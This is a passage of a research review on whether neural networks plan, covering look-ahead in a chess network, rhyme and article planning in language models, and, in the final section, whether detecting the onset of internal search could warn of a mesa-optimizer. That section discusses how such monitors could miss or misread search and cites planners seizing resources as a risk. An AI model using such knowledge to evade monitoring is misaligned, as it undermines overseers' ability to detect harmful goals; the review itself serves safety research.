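A network without that memory can still plan within each move. In a network trained to start its calculation afresh at every move, a probe could read future box pushes about as well as in the recurrent network, with an F1 of 0.845, and the plan improved from the early layers to the middle ones. But this network cannot carry a plan over to the next move, so waiting does not improve the plan and the player has no reason to pace. A test based on extra thinking time would therefore miss any such planning.

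## A chess network whose look-ahead is sometimes overruled

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, explores many lines of play with a tree search like AlphaZero's. Its policy network guides which moves the search tries first. Researchers can also let the policy network play without the search. It then runs one fixed calculation on the position and gives a probability to each legal move. The network starts afresh at every move, so any look-ahead has to happen within that single calculation. Playing this way, it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

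Leela's developers trained the policy network to imitate a search. In each training position, it learned to match the share of the search that had gone to each move. Unlike the Sokoban network, it had a planner to copy, one with the rules of chess built in. It might have just stored what the planner tended to do in similar positions, in which case it would play good moves without looking ahead.

The network is a transformer, like most language models, and it treats the 64 squares of the board much as those models treat words. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn. In every layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares. The score for a move depends only on the final numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. If the network also stores information about future moves on the squares they involve, researchers know where to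 look for it.

### Looking for the third move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, chose positions where look-ahead was likely. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a best line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve them. They also discarded puzzles that the full network got wrong, because they could not tell which line it might have been following. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

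The researchers first tested whether the landing square of the third move (h4 in this example) mattered to the choice of the first. They altered each position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, and kept alterations that changed Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activity at one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered position. This technique is activation patching. Its effect is the drop in the log odds of the correct move:

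log odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the network gives to that move. Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle produced an average drop of only 0.55.

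The third move can affect the network's choice of first move only if information travels between their squares, and one attention head in layer 12 often carries it. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single number in that head that controls how much the first move's landing square receives from the third's. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. Zeroing this one reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together.

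Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, such as the knight's jump. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers took the piece that would make the third move and stopped its heads from carrying information out of the square where it would land. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. The network therefore seems to use both where the piece will land and what it could do from there.

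Finally, a probe given the landing square of the first move identified the landing square of the third with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

These results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in the selected puzzles, but they don't show how often it does so elsewhere. The researchers kept about 2.5% of the original puzzles. That figure doesn't estimate how often Leela looks ahead, because some of the discarded puzzles may also have involved look-ahead, and puzzles are much more tactical than ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% of the original set. The results were weaker in the selected puzzles where the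 reply landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the first piece where it landed and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head stood out. The head also had a larger effect in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in longer lines without a checkmate. A detector that monitored only the first head would therefore miss look-ahead in many positions.

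Look-ahead also extends beyond the third move. Changing the activity at the landing square of the fifth move affected the first move in most of the groups Cruz examined. A probe did much worse on the seventh move, the player's own fourth, than on nearer moves, but still better than a probe on a random network, so seven moves seems close to the limit.

To test whether the network looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other. Part of this effect arises because probabilities add up to 1, so making one of two favoured moves less likely makes the other more likely. Still, the result shows that each line's third move supports that line's first move, so the network follows both lines at once. It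 does not show a separate step that compares the final positions of the two lines. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

All of this concerns puzzles that Leela solves, apart from those with two good moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that it gets wrong. To find which move the network would have chosen if its calculation had ended at a given layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the network's normal output. This method, adapted from the logit lens, involves no extra training, so it cannot learn to solve the puzzles as a probe might.

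The moves read from deeper layers are better. In a tournament between the layers, which the researchers number from 0 to 14, the rating rose from 993 after layer 5 to 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13. The complete network reached 2,268. Progress on individual puzzles was less steady, because the correct move often ranked first at some layer and then fell below another move. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if this happens and the network's final choice is wrong.

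They collected forgotten puzzles using the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also kept only puzzles where the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been made, which suggests that it could handle the rest of the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones from the original filters, so forgetting is common among hard puzzles. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks too.

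The correct move could still have ranked first because of a crude preference. Early layers favour captures, and 78% of the forgotten solutions begin with one. With so many layers to read from, such a preference will sometimes rank the correct move first in at least one of them.

### A forgotten mate in two

One forgotten puzzle shows more than the crude preference. The player to move can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver checkmate on the next move. Every other move loses, including a similar-looking queen capture on h2, which also gives check but achieves nothing. The table gives the probability of these two captures and of the move the network finally chose, a quiet queen retreat to c8.

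| Move read after | Queen takes f1 (correct) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The correct capture already ranked first after layer 0, which is too early for much look-ahead. At that point both captures had high probabilities, as they would if the network merely favoured captures that give check. Layer 12 separated them, raising the correct capture to 88% and reducing the unsound one to almost zero. Layer 12 also contains the head that carries information from the third move to the first, so the timing fits look-ahead. The last two layers then dropped the correct capture to fourth place, behind three quiet moves.

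Look-ahead still had some influence on the output. When Sandmann and colleagues removed the single number in layer 12 that links the third move's square to that of the first move, the probability of the correct capture fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

### Whether the look-ahead still works

The earlier experiments gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing the single link in layer 12 had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 numbers. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. This gap may not indicate weaker look-ahead, since probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten set.

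These results show that look-ahead is usually present, but not that it produced every correct move in the middle layers. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the link in layer 12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised this to 44.4%, while cutting the strongest other link in each head instead removed the move from first place in only 7.5%. Because information can also travel by other routes, 44.4% is a minimum for the share of puzzles where the move's rank depended on look-ahead. In some of the remaining puzzles, though, a simple bias toward checks and captures may have been enough.

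A separate output of the network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The researchers compared moves by making each one and giving the network the new position. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. From the original position, however, its average estimate of the chance of winning was only 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the correct move, so it had also missed most of these wins before the move was made.

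The network was trained to imitate a search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles and found that it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them, so a faulty training objective does not explain why the network rejected the sacrifices. The network probably never saw these positions during training, and it applied a preference that worked well elsewhere but was wrong here.

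### A late preference for safe play

The forgotten solutions are mostly violent. About 87% involve a sacrifice and 77% begin with a check, but in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. To measure this shift in more general terms, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written scores for features such as king safety in an old version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. For each layer they calculated

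preference = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(now)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, c is the score for one feature, and the sum is over all legal moves. Suppose that a layer gives 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that reduces it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. In 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

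That pattern is only a correlation, so the researchers changed the preference directly:

new activity = old activity + α × average size of the activity × direction

The direction is the one that most increases the network's preference for a given feature, so a negative α reduces that preference. The most effective change weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, with α = −0.5 in layer 13. The researchers chose this setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that weren't used to choose it.

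This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to forgetting, but the figure probably overstates how specific the effect is. Puzzles reward bold moves, so making a network bolder should help whether or not look-ahead had found the solution. With the same change, the network solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Random changes of the same size helped much less, and a general preference for captures and checks did not fully explain the benefit.

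In another experiment, the researchers made the network more aggressive in layer 2 and followed 240 forgotten puzzles that it then solved. The correct move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. The early change had mostly weakened the late override and left the solution in the middle layers much as it was.

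The final layer is still useful overall, since the network's rating rises by about 600 points between layer 13 and the output. The complete engine can also solve the forgotten puzzles with enough outside search, but more search is needed because of the final layer. A network that plays without search can't correct these mistakes in this way.

### What different tests would report

Suppose an experimenter could see only the network's moves and altered the mate in two so that the queen sacrifice no longer worked. The network would probably play a quiet move in both the original and the altered position. Its choice would seem not to depend on what the sacrifice leads to, like that of an animal that fails a devaluation test, so the experimenter would report a habit. Another experimenter, using a probe and activation patching, would find a future move in the network's activity, show that it affects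 the probability of the first move, and report planning.

Neither "planning" nor "habit" fully describes this case. One of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning is that it influences how the agent acts, and here look-ahead changes the probabilities without deciding the move. "Habit" is not quite the right word because the network is applying a general preference for safe moves that training reinforced in other positions, rather than repeating a response it practised in this one.

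To detect planning in a network like this, researchers need to measure both whether it looks ahead and how often its actions follow that look-ahead. The Sokoban experiments did this by changing the plan and checking whether the player took the new route. In Leela, an average over many positions could hide the times look-ahead is overruled, since it may control the move in most positions but not in exactly those that call for a sacrifice.

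The final layers work a little like the arbitration between planning and habit proposed in theories of the brain. Weakening the network's preference for safety also resembles silencing the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained mice. Both comparisons are interpretations that Sandmann and colleagues do not make. They describe a learned preference that overrides a calculated solution, but have not worked out how the network implements it.

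An arbitrator would have to change how much weight look-ahead receives, depending on something such as its reliability. The final layers might do something simpler, like adding a fixed bonus to safe moves:

score of a move = w × support from look-ahead + b × safety

If the weight on look-ahead (w) and the bonus for safety (b) are the same in every position, the network is only adding two influences, and it picks the safer move whenever b is large enough. To test this, researchers could compare positions where the sacrifices are equally risky but the continuations differ in certainty, such as a forced checkmate and a line with several plausible replies. If the network weights look-ahead by its reliability, w should be larger in the forced line. Researchers could also strengthen the signal for the third move in the middle layers and check whether b shrinks or stays the same and is outweighed.

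## Planning and improvising inside language models

Leela's policy network computes each move from scratch. A language model also chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can reuse the activity it computed for earlier tokens. It could therefore choose a word well before writing it and pick the words in between to lead to it.

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether a language model plans. Suppose the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model that plans might pick "rabbit" before it starts the second line, then write a line that can end with that word. A model that improvises writes any plausible line and looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end. Either method can produce a good couplet.

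In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to represent one concept. At the line break after "grab it" in a poem, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and Haiku then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with its ending (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026, *What's the plan?*). The team could also inject a word that didn't fit, such as "green". *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives the success rate of such injections as 70% across 25 poems. The Anthropic team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examined, so Haiku may not always plan, or the method may miss some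 plans.

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so most later work uses open models.

### Two criteria applied to one couplet

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea behind the Haiku experiments into two criteria. While a model is predicting its next token, it is planning for a later one if some feature meets both:

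- **Future-token encoding.** The later token is among those that the feature most strongly promotes.
- **Precursor influence.** If the researchers subtract the feature at an earlier position and let the model write on from there, the next token changes, at least one token on the way changes, and the later token disappears.

Nainani and colleagues classify a case as improvisation when a feature promotes the later token but has an effect only immediately before the model writes it. They leave a case unclassified if the later token already appears in the prompt, since the feature might only reflect the prompt, or if subtracting the feature makes the model write nonsense.

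They gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To check whether the model was already aiming for "habit" when it wrote, say, "tasty", their procedure works as follows:

1. Find a small set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction of "tasty" when all the others are off. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position.
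2. Keep the features that promote a later token, such as "habit", and group those that share a target and a position.
3. Subtract each group and let the model rewrite the line. The group passes if "tasty" changes, something between it and the ending changes, and "habit" disappears.
4. For a group that passes, work backwards to find the earliest moment at which it has this effect.
5. Test the remaining features just before "habit". Those that matter only there count as improvisation.

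No group passed for any of the words before "habit". Nainani and colleagues then looked at how the model chose the final word and found some features for sounds such as "et" and others for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". "Habit" fits both, so the model could find it at the last moment without preparing for it.

This is weaker evidence against planning than the Haiku result is for it, because the procedure can only detect plans that its features capture, and Nainani and colleagues examined only one type of component in each layer.

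### Switching between similar programs

Nainani and colleagues also ran the procedure on 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B had solved. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11. The other 36 received neither label.

In one planning task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and produced a program that failed its test.

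The model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next within a task. Its weights didn't change, so this looks like the fast switching that theories of arbitration are meant to explain. But Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when the model switched. Because 36 tasks were unlabelled, some of the apparent switching could also come from gaps in detection.

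Of the 24 labelled tasks, the base model (the version before instruction tuning) solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It planned in many of the planning tasks, but sometimes toward the wrong token. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have improved planning that was already there, although the planning tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

### "A" or "an"

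In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for what they call latent planning, which is planning that a model does not write out. The model must have an internal representation of a word that causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may form at "Texas" and lead the model to write "Austin" two words later. This is only forward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

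Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model must already represent the word "accountant". They tested five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. When the correct article was "a", all five were right more than 80% of the time. When it was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4B model did better, the 8B model did better still, and only the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time.

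The researchers found features for the planned noun at the word "is". Switching them off made the models worse at writing "an", and multiplying them by five made the models much better in cases they had been getting wrong. The boost also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these had some of the mechanism for planning even though they often didn't use it. Neither change made much difference when the answer was "a", which is much more common in English. A model can apparently write "a" by default, so the plan matters mainly when the answer is "an".

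Two simpler explanations need to be ruled out. The first is that an "accountant" feature might favour "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features but froze all the others, the effect was much weaker, so the noun features must work partly through intermediate features, such as ones for saying "an". The second is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for "there is 1 dog", where the models had to work out the number before choosing between "is" and "are", and where the researchers found similar planning features. Smaller models could often calculate the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

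This is good evidence of planning across a gap of one word. The planning is simpler than the kind Bush and colleagues looked for in Sokoban, because it requires only a target and a way to prepare for it.

### Do larger models plan a whole line?

Hanna and Ameisen next tested the same models on 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, mostly by a method close to improvisation. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the sound it had to match from the end of the first line.

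Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, and it also changed some of the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether these new words helped the model reach the new rhyme. They took the original second line and the altered one, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish both while they steered it toward the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with either line, so the altered words gave it little help.

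This result also exposes a gap in the criteria of Nainani and colleagues. Precursor influence requires an intervention to change the words before the target, but doesn't require those words to prepare for it. An intervention could therefore meet this criterion by disrupting the line, even if the model had no plan.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They call implicit planning universal, although weaker in small models. They changed the rhyme by adding a vector to the model's activity at a single token at the end of the first line:

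steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

Each average came from 85 first lines with the same rhyme. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing", but when steered toward "-ight", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

To test whether a line led toward its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word, then asked each model to supply the last word again. Without the first line to rhyme with, the models could use only the wording of the remaining line. All of them still produced the right rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

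The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last few words set up the rhyme, as in "bathed in a golden". Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning over such short stretches. In the larger models, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen's test may also understate planning, because the model was still being pushed strongly toward the new rhyme while it finished each line, so the wording could make less difference.

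The steering vector could also carry meaning as well as sound, because "night" and "light" are common "-ight" words and may influence the average for that rhyme. A line about golden light might then come from a change of subject rather than planning for a rhyme. On balance, the evidence suggests that many models plan a short way ahead, that larger models do so more, and that Qwen3 models up to 14B do little planning of whole lines.

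### Rhyme information that a model holds but doesn't use

If a model has chosen its rhyme before starting the second line of a couplet, the line break is a natural place to store it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for it there in 14 models from three families. In ordinary text, a probe predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme word much better, even though that word also came about eight tokens later on average. This probe's advantage over one placed a token later grew with model size.

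Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They used activation patching, as in the Leela experiments. They copied a model's activity at one token of a line ending in "fear" into the same line ending in "fright", then checked whether the couplet now rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activity in every layer at once.

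| Model | Activity copied at the last word | Activity copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the information about the rhyme at the line break. Every other model also held this information there, but replacing it made almost no difference. The line break may simply carry over information from the word before it.

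In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Copying activity at the last word works well in the early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as copying at the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Copying only what those heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing all the activity at the line break in the best single layer. These figures come from five pairs of lines, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between this model and the others is very large.

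The high numbers for the last word are not evidence of planning. Replacing the activity at "fright" with the activity at "fear" is much like changing the word itself, and a model that improvises would also use that word to produce a rhyme. The same objection applies to steering at the last word, so Maar and colleagues' case depends on their test of the wording.

Jacopin's experiments on two small models show that the position where an injection works can easily be mistaken for evidence of planning. The first version of the paper presented them as a replication of the Haiku result because injecting a rhyme worked at only one position. In one poem, the model was about to complete "And found a hidden passage". Injecting "around" at the last position raised that word's probability to 46%, while injecting it at any earlier position left it at about 0.00000005. But at the last position only the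 rhyme word was still missing, so an improvising model would also choose it there. Jacopin later tested the line break, found that the same intervention had no effect there, and corrected the paper.

Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues found that steering there had a pronounced effect in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but Ma and Rui found no effect in Llama 3 70B. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Claude model, does seem to use it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to translate a model's activity into text and back. The researchers applied it to Opus at the line break of the carrot couplet, and the resulting text mentioned a rabbit. They edited the text to mention a mouse, converted the difference back into activity and added that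 to the model. Opus then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", although the edit worked only about half the time and some of the results were odd.

### One target or several

Most of these experiments track a single future word, so they can show that a model has a target, but not that it compared alternatives and chose the one with the best result. In one partial exception, Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and it wrote a line ending in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit".

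Nainani and colleagues found a clearer case of competition in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, for which the correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. One set of features promoted the "2" in this formula, while another promoted a minus sign from an incorrect formula. Without intervention, the model wrote the incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct one. Two plans were evidently active, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model had evaluated either.

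Ustaomeroglu et al. (2026), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also report that models retain information about correct continuations they don't use, and that how far ahead they plan depends on the task. A model must retain an alternative to compare it with others, but Ma and Rui's results show that a model can hold information without acting on it.

### What would make a model switch

The theories of arbitration predict that an agent will plan more when its model of the task is reliable and when planning is worth the effort. None of the couplet experiments varied either condition while keeping the task the same.

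The closest experiments vary what the model has to do with a piece of information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of internal representations in Claude models that stand for concepts the model could put into words. Some of these represent plans. After a first line ending in "night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 was going to end the second line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", changing an earlier word to suit the new ending.

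The researchers then gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". The model now answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, the model broke lines at a consistent length without using these representations for the number of characters. When it was asked how long a line was, the number appeared among these representations and controlled the answer.

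The model therefore switches between at least two ways of using the same information, depending on the question it receives. The paper calls them automatic and flexible processing. Automatic processing is not quite habit, because continuing a Spanish passage in Spanish is the right response, and nobody tested whether the model would keep doing it once the outcome had lost its value.

Researchers could test the theories more directly by adapting the "a" or "an" task. They could give the model some descriptions that fit only an accountant and others that fit an accountant and a bookkeeper equally well, then measure how strongly the noun features affect the article in each case. If the model weights its plan by reliability, the features should have less influence when both nouns fit, and the drop should be larger than the change in the nouns' probabilities alone would produce.

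The burden of planning is harder to vary, because a language model saves no time by improvising unless it would otherwise have written out its plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this burden falls mainly in training. A model has to learn a separate way of planning backwards for each kind of task, so this may happen only after it has exhausted simpler ways to improve its predictions. Ordinary training on text also puts little pressure on a model to learn to plan, because if it fails to predict "an", the text supplies the word anyway, and the model can then easily predict "accountant". A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from the "a" it wrote, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

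## Whether the onset of planning can warn of mesa-optimization

Several of the networks described so far learned to look ahead without being programmed to. A Sokoban player that plans is harmless, but a mesa-optimizer might not be, because it searches for ways to achieve an objective that its programmers didn't choose. If a mesa-optimizer has to plan, developers could watch for the onset of planning during training and treat it as an early warning.

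This proposal depends on four claims:

1. A mesa-optimizer has to search internally.
2. When a network starts to search, the change leaves a trace that researchers can measure.
3. Researchers can tell this trace from everything else that changes during training.
4. Once they have found the search, they can find the objective it serves.

### Harmful goals without search

A mesa-optimizer searches by definition, so a perfect detector of search would never miss one, but it could miss other networks with harmful goals. The imagined agent that seeks red things instead of doors does not need to plan a route. In a maze with blue doors, rules such as "if something red is on the left, turn left" would also take it to the wrong place, and the detector would find no search. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, researchers were already studying learned goals that differ from the training reward when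 nobody had an example of a mesa-optimizer.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mild case of a misleading goal. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weights model, to move through small mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door, which made the key useless. The model picked up the key in 17% of attempts at these mazes, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In mazes with two equally good routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Such an association could lead a model away from its goal without any search.

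The main reply is that search makes a wrong goal more dangerous. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) called planning for long-term goals the most likely source of existential risk that requires no human intervention. Many goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so a capable planner could work out that it should seize some. A collection of rules would seize resources only if training had happened to reinforce something similar. This is a good reason to look for search, but finding none would not show that a network's goals are safe.

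### Search that leaves little trace

The best evidence that the onset of search can be measured comes from the Sokoban network, whose plans became readable at about the same checkpoints where it began to benefit from extra time. But that network is an unusually easy case. It applies the same weights at every tick, so one small routine can extend a route repeatedly, and its hidden state is laid out like the board, so researchers know where to look for the plan.

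A transformer runs each layer only once per token. NicholasKees and janus note that it would have to learn a separate copy of any routine it needed several times for one prediction. Such a network may more easily learn a mixture of rules of thumb and fragments of search, spread over many layers. It could then optimize without forming a distinct search module. Its ability to optimize might also grow too gradually for any one checkpoint to mark the onset.

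Researchers can also look for search in the wrong format. One group that tried to read planned positions from a chess network assumed that it would represent imagined positions in the same way as the real one. They first tested the idea on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They trained a network to predict how many cells would be alive a few steps later, and a decoder to reconstruct the starting grid from the network's early activity. Applied to later activity, the decoder produced grids that resembled the true intermediate ones, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.93. The decoder had recovered a future that the network simulated, although the network was not planning.

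The same method failed on an AlphaZero-style chess network. The decoded boards often looked like the current position with a few pieces added or removed at random. Some layers produced legal queen moves, but not consistently. The network may not search, or it may represent future positions in a form the decoder could not read. Leela, a different chess network, stores information about future moves at the squares they involve, so a tool built to decode a complete future board could easily miss its look-ahead.

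A positive result can also mislead. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe that is meant to detect king safety but responds to the number of pieces on the board. A useful monitor would therefore need more than one method, including some that change the network's activity.

### Two meanings of mesa-optimization

Even a method that correctly detects optimization may detect the wrong kind. Researchers also use "mesa-optimization" for a way in which language models might learn from their prompts. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They concluded that the trained networks fit a small model to each sequence as they read it, while their weights stay fixed. For a sequence of single numbers, the simplest version of the objective is

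L(Φ) = Σ ½(s_{t+1} − Φs_t)²

where s_t is the number at position t, Φ is a multiplier that the network has to find, and the sum is over the pairs it has seen so far.

Suppose that the sequence begins 1, 2, 4 and the network starts with Φ = 0. One step of gradient descent changes Φ by a small multiple of Σ s_t(s_{t+1} − Φs_t). If that multiple is 0.1, the first step gives

Φ = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

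so the network would predict that 4 comes next. Two more steps would raise Φ to 1.5 and then 1.75, and the prediction to 6 and then 7, approaching the correct answer of 8. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer layer can perform one step of this kind.

The name is reasonable because the network learned during training to optimize an internal objective. But that objective is only to predict the current sequence. The network does not compare actions or try to bring anything about, so Taufeeque and colleagues say that this is not agentic behaviour.

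It is also unclear how far the result extends. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a transformer learns to take one step of gradient descent if its training data meet a certain condition, but does not in general perform ordinary gradient descent. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found little research on whether transformers learn more complex tasks this way, and called for better ways to distinguish mesa-optimization from other kinds of learning from a prompt.

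The confusion matters for a monitor because this kind of optimization can also benefit from extra computation. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built language models with up to a billion weights whose layers solve a fitting problem at every token. The programmers supplied the solver, so training did not have to discover it. The solver can repeat its calculation until the error is small enough, so some inputs receive more steps than others, even though the models are not considering any future action. A monitor that treated a benefit from extra computation as proof of planning could raise an alarm over a model that was only fitting its prompt more closely.

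### From a search to its objective

Developers usually want a model to plan toward the intended goal, so finding that it searches for actions would not show that anything was wrong. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a model uses in its search, the mesa-objective, from the one an observer would infer from its behaviour. An observer can attribute an objective to anything, even a bottle cap, by treating whatever it does as its goal. Two models with different mesa-objectives may behave identically throughout training. The monitor is useful only if finding the search makes the mesa-objective easier to identify.

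A search that works for many goals makes this more likely, because it must take the goal as an input, as a route planner takes a destination. Researchers could try to read the target if they found the part of the network that supplies it. But as NicholasKees and janus acknowledge, nobody knows what form a target takes in a learned search. The search may also use temporary targets. When Arghal and colleagues put a locked door in the way, their model fetched the key every time. If researchers found that its search was targeting the key, they would have identified only a step toward the goal square.

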